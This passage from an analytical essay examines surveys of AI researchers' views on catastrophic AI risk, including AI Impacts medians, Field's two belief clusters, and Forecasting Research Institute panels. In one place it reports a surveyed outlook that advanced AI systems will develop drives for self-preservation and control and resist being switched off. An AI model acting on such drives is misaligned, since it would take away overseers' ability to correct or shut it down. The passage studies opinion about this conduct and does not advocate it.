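By the same arithmetic, earlier dates cannot explain why the median doubled between 2023 and 2024, when the date moved by only five years. Respondents may have come to think disaster more likely once such machines exist, which would be a separate change of belief. The 2024 sample may also have been more worried to begin with. Or the median may exaggerate a small shift, because people usually answer in round numbers. When AI Impacts pooled the 2024 answers to all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a risk of at least 10 per cent. If two in every hundred had written 5 instead of 10, the median would have been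 below 10.

The surveys also give some support to the view that speech changed more than belief. Grace reports that the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2023, so a typical researcher already saw a real chance of such outcomes when few were discussing them in public. But people who could hardly remember thinking about the subject also gave 5 per cent. Some critics suspect that respondents who are not used to probabilities say 5 per cent when they mean something far smaller. If so, the unchanged median may show only that researchers in both years used 5 per cent to mean "unlikely".

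Researchers' views on policy changed little even as their estimates of the risk rose. When asked in 2024 which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent of respondents chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace had grown from 5 to 9 per cent, and 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety. If the whole field had changed its outlook at once, opinion on the pace of development should have moved much further.

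### Why separate samples cannot show a change of mind

AI Impacts questioned a new sample in each round, so its surveys can't show how many researchers changed their minds. Suppose 30 out of 100 researchers are worried in one survey and 50 out of 100 in the next. Twenty calm researchers may have become worried while everyone else kept their view, or 35 may have become worried while 15 others calmed down. It is also possible that nobody changed their mind, and that 20 calm authors stopped publishing and 20 worried newcomers replaced them.

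The medians also don't show which beliefs go together. If the median date moves closer and the median risk rises, the researchers who shortened their forecasts may not be the ones who became more worried. We therefore can't tell from medians whether an individual researcher's beliefs changed all at once or one by one.

The forecasts of when AI will outperform people raise a doubt about how tightly researchers' beliefs are linked. Machines that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation, yet in 2024 the median dates for the two were 56 years apart. This shows that the forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question, which should not easily sway a person with a firm, well-connected picture of the future. It does not prove that individual researchers contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts gives most of its questions to a randomly chosen part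 of the sample.

### Field's two clusters

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at how each person's beliefs fit together. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that also supported the survey. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

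Some of the ratings tended to rise and fall together, and Field sorted these into two outlooks. The "AI as controllable tool" outlook is that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, that people can always turn them off if they misbehave, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The "AI as uncontrollable agent" outlook is that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

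Field's clusters resemble the coherence theorists' picture, but they group statements rather than people. Field linked two statements if their ratings had a correlation of at least 0.25, and a smooth range of opinion from calm to alarmed would produce such links as easily as two separate camps. The clusters therefore don't show that the two outlooks are polarised camps, as Growiec and Prettner described them.

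The published averages do not show whether respondents split into two groups or held a range of views. Ratings of the statement that future AI will be a tool without goals had a mean of 3.06 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.07. If half the respondents had chosen 2 and half had chosen 4, the mean would be 3 and the standard deviation 1. If 40 per cent had chosen 3, with 20 per cent each on 2 and 4 and 10 per cent each on 1 and 5, the mean would also be 3 and the standard deviation about 1.1.

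The survey also found that 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, although the statements belong to opposite clusters. A person can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that others exaggerate it. Still, someone's view on one of these questions is an unreliable guide to their view on the other.

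### Unfamiliar concepts and low concern

Field also asked respondents how well they knew some of the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence, a subject of the 2019 Facebook debate, well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew less about such ideas tended to be less concerned. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

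Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. But the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that the risks are overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity would account for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. The cause may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The safety researchers in the sample, who know these terms from their work, disagreed strongly that people can always turn AI off, with an average rating of 1.29 against 2.93 for academics.

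AI Impacts found no such gap in its 2023 survey. Individual cases don't show a simple link between knowing the arguments and worrying about AI risk either. Bengio knew Russell's argument in 2019 but didn't become worried for another three years. LeCun has debated instrumental convergence with Russell and is still not worried.

Finding two clusters at one date does not show that anybody jumped from one to the other. Some people may have entered a cluster through, for instance, training in an engineering laboratory or a safety fellowship, and stayed there. Others may have drifted across over several years. Coherence theory predicts that few people will stay in the middle for long, because it holds that mixed beliefs are unstable. Testing that would require surveying the same people repeatedly.

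Field did so on a small scale by having respondents rate the statements before and after reading a short text. Some read a summary of the alignment problem by Russell, some an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, and some a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A comparison group read a *WIRED* article on AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

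The experiment was too weak to confirm Field's view that this resistance is a sign of robust, coherent worldviews. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and they read for less than five minutes. A wholesale change that happens to one researcher in 50 would probably not have shown up.

### Sceptics and worried experts in debate

The Forecasting Research Institute gave two opposed groups much more time to persuade each other. Its forecasting tournament in summer 2022 had found large disagreements about threats to humanity between specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. In April and May 2023, its researchers brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

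The researchers called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The concerned participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute summary, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups spent many hours on the task but still ended up far apart. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in a passage reprinted by the blog Ethical Psychology, concluded that lack of information could not explain the disagreement, because so much exposure to contrary opinions would then have changed people's beliefs more.

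The gap between the two groups is very wide when measured in odds. Twenty per cent is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12 per cent is about 1 to 832. By Bayes' theorem, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not to reach the other group's estimate. About five independent observations, each three times more probable if the catastrophe is coming, would be enough. A debate that mostly goes over known arguments is unlikely to provide that much evidence.

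The participants debated during the same weeks that Hinton left Google and Bengio was reaching a conclusion about control through his reading. Argument alone changed few participants' minds. But the Institute recruited people who disagreed strongly, and they may have been among the least likely to be persuaded. A study of 22 people is also too small to show how often others would be.

Even some of the sceptics thought there was a real chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years, according to an interview with Karger in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). These sceptics differ from the concerned partly over when the danger will come, much as Hinton's views in 2023 differed from his views in 2015. On the piecemeal view, they should become worried if they come to expect advanced AI much sooner.

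### The same forecasters nine months apart

The Institute now surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it can track changes in individuals' views. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050 among the panel's experts and 2047 among its superforecasters. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI as an affordable system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters, who made up most of the sceptics in 2023, no longer expected AGI later than the experts did.

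Those dates come from a single round, so they can't show whether views changed. But the panel answered another question twice, first in summer 2025, about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. On its ten-point scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

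Most people changed little, with 74 per cent staying within one point of their earlier forecast. Forecasts rose by more than a point for 15 per cent (roughly 40 people) and fell by more than a point for 11 per cent (roughly 29 people). These larger moves partly cancelled out, so the averages rose only slightly, and surveys of separate samples could not have revealed them. The figures cover one belief, so they do not show whether the people who moved also changed their minds about control or policy.

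A modest shift in experts' views also looked larger when the Institute counted how many thought each outcome the most likely. The share who favoured "technology of the century" grew from 38 to 53 per cent, though the experts' average had risen by only a fifth of a point.

The panel's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3 hours and 24 minutes. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

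All these surveys predate the break-ins of summer 2026. In early October, the news site Cybernews questioned a smaller group of 103 AI researchers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over four in ten gave at least a 10 per cent chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 51 per cent gave at least that chance to extinction or a similar outcome. Nearly 40 per cent of the Cybernews group wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt. In 2024, 34 per cent had preferred a slower pace. The samples and questions differ too much for a firm comparison, but taken at face value, the two surveys suggest that researchers' policy views changed and their estimates of the risk did not.
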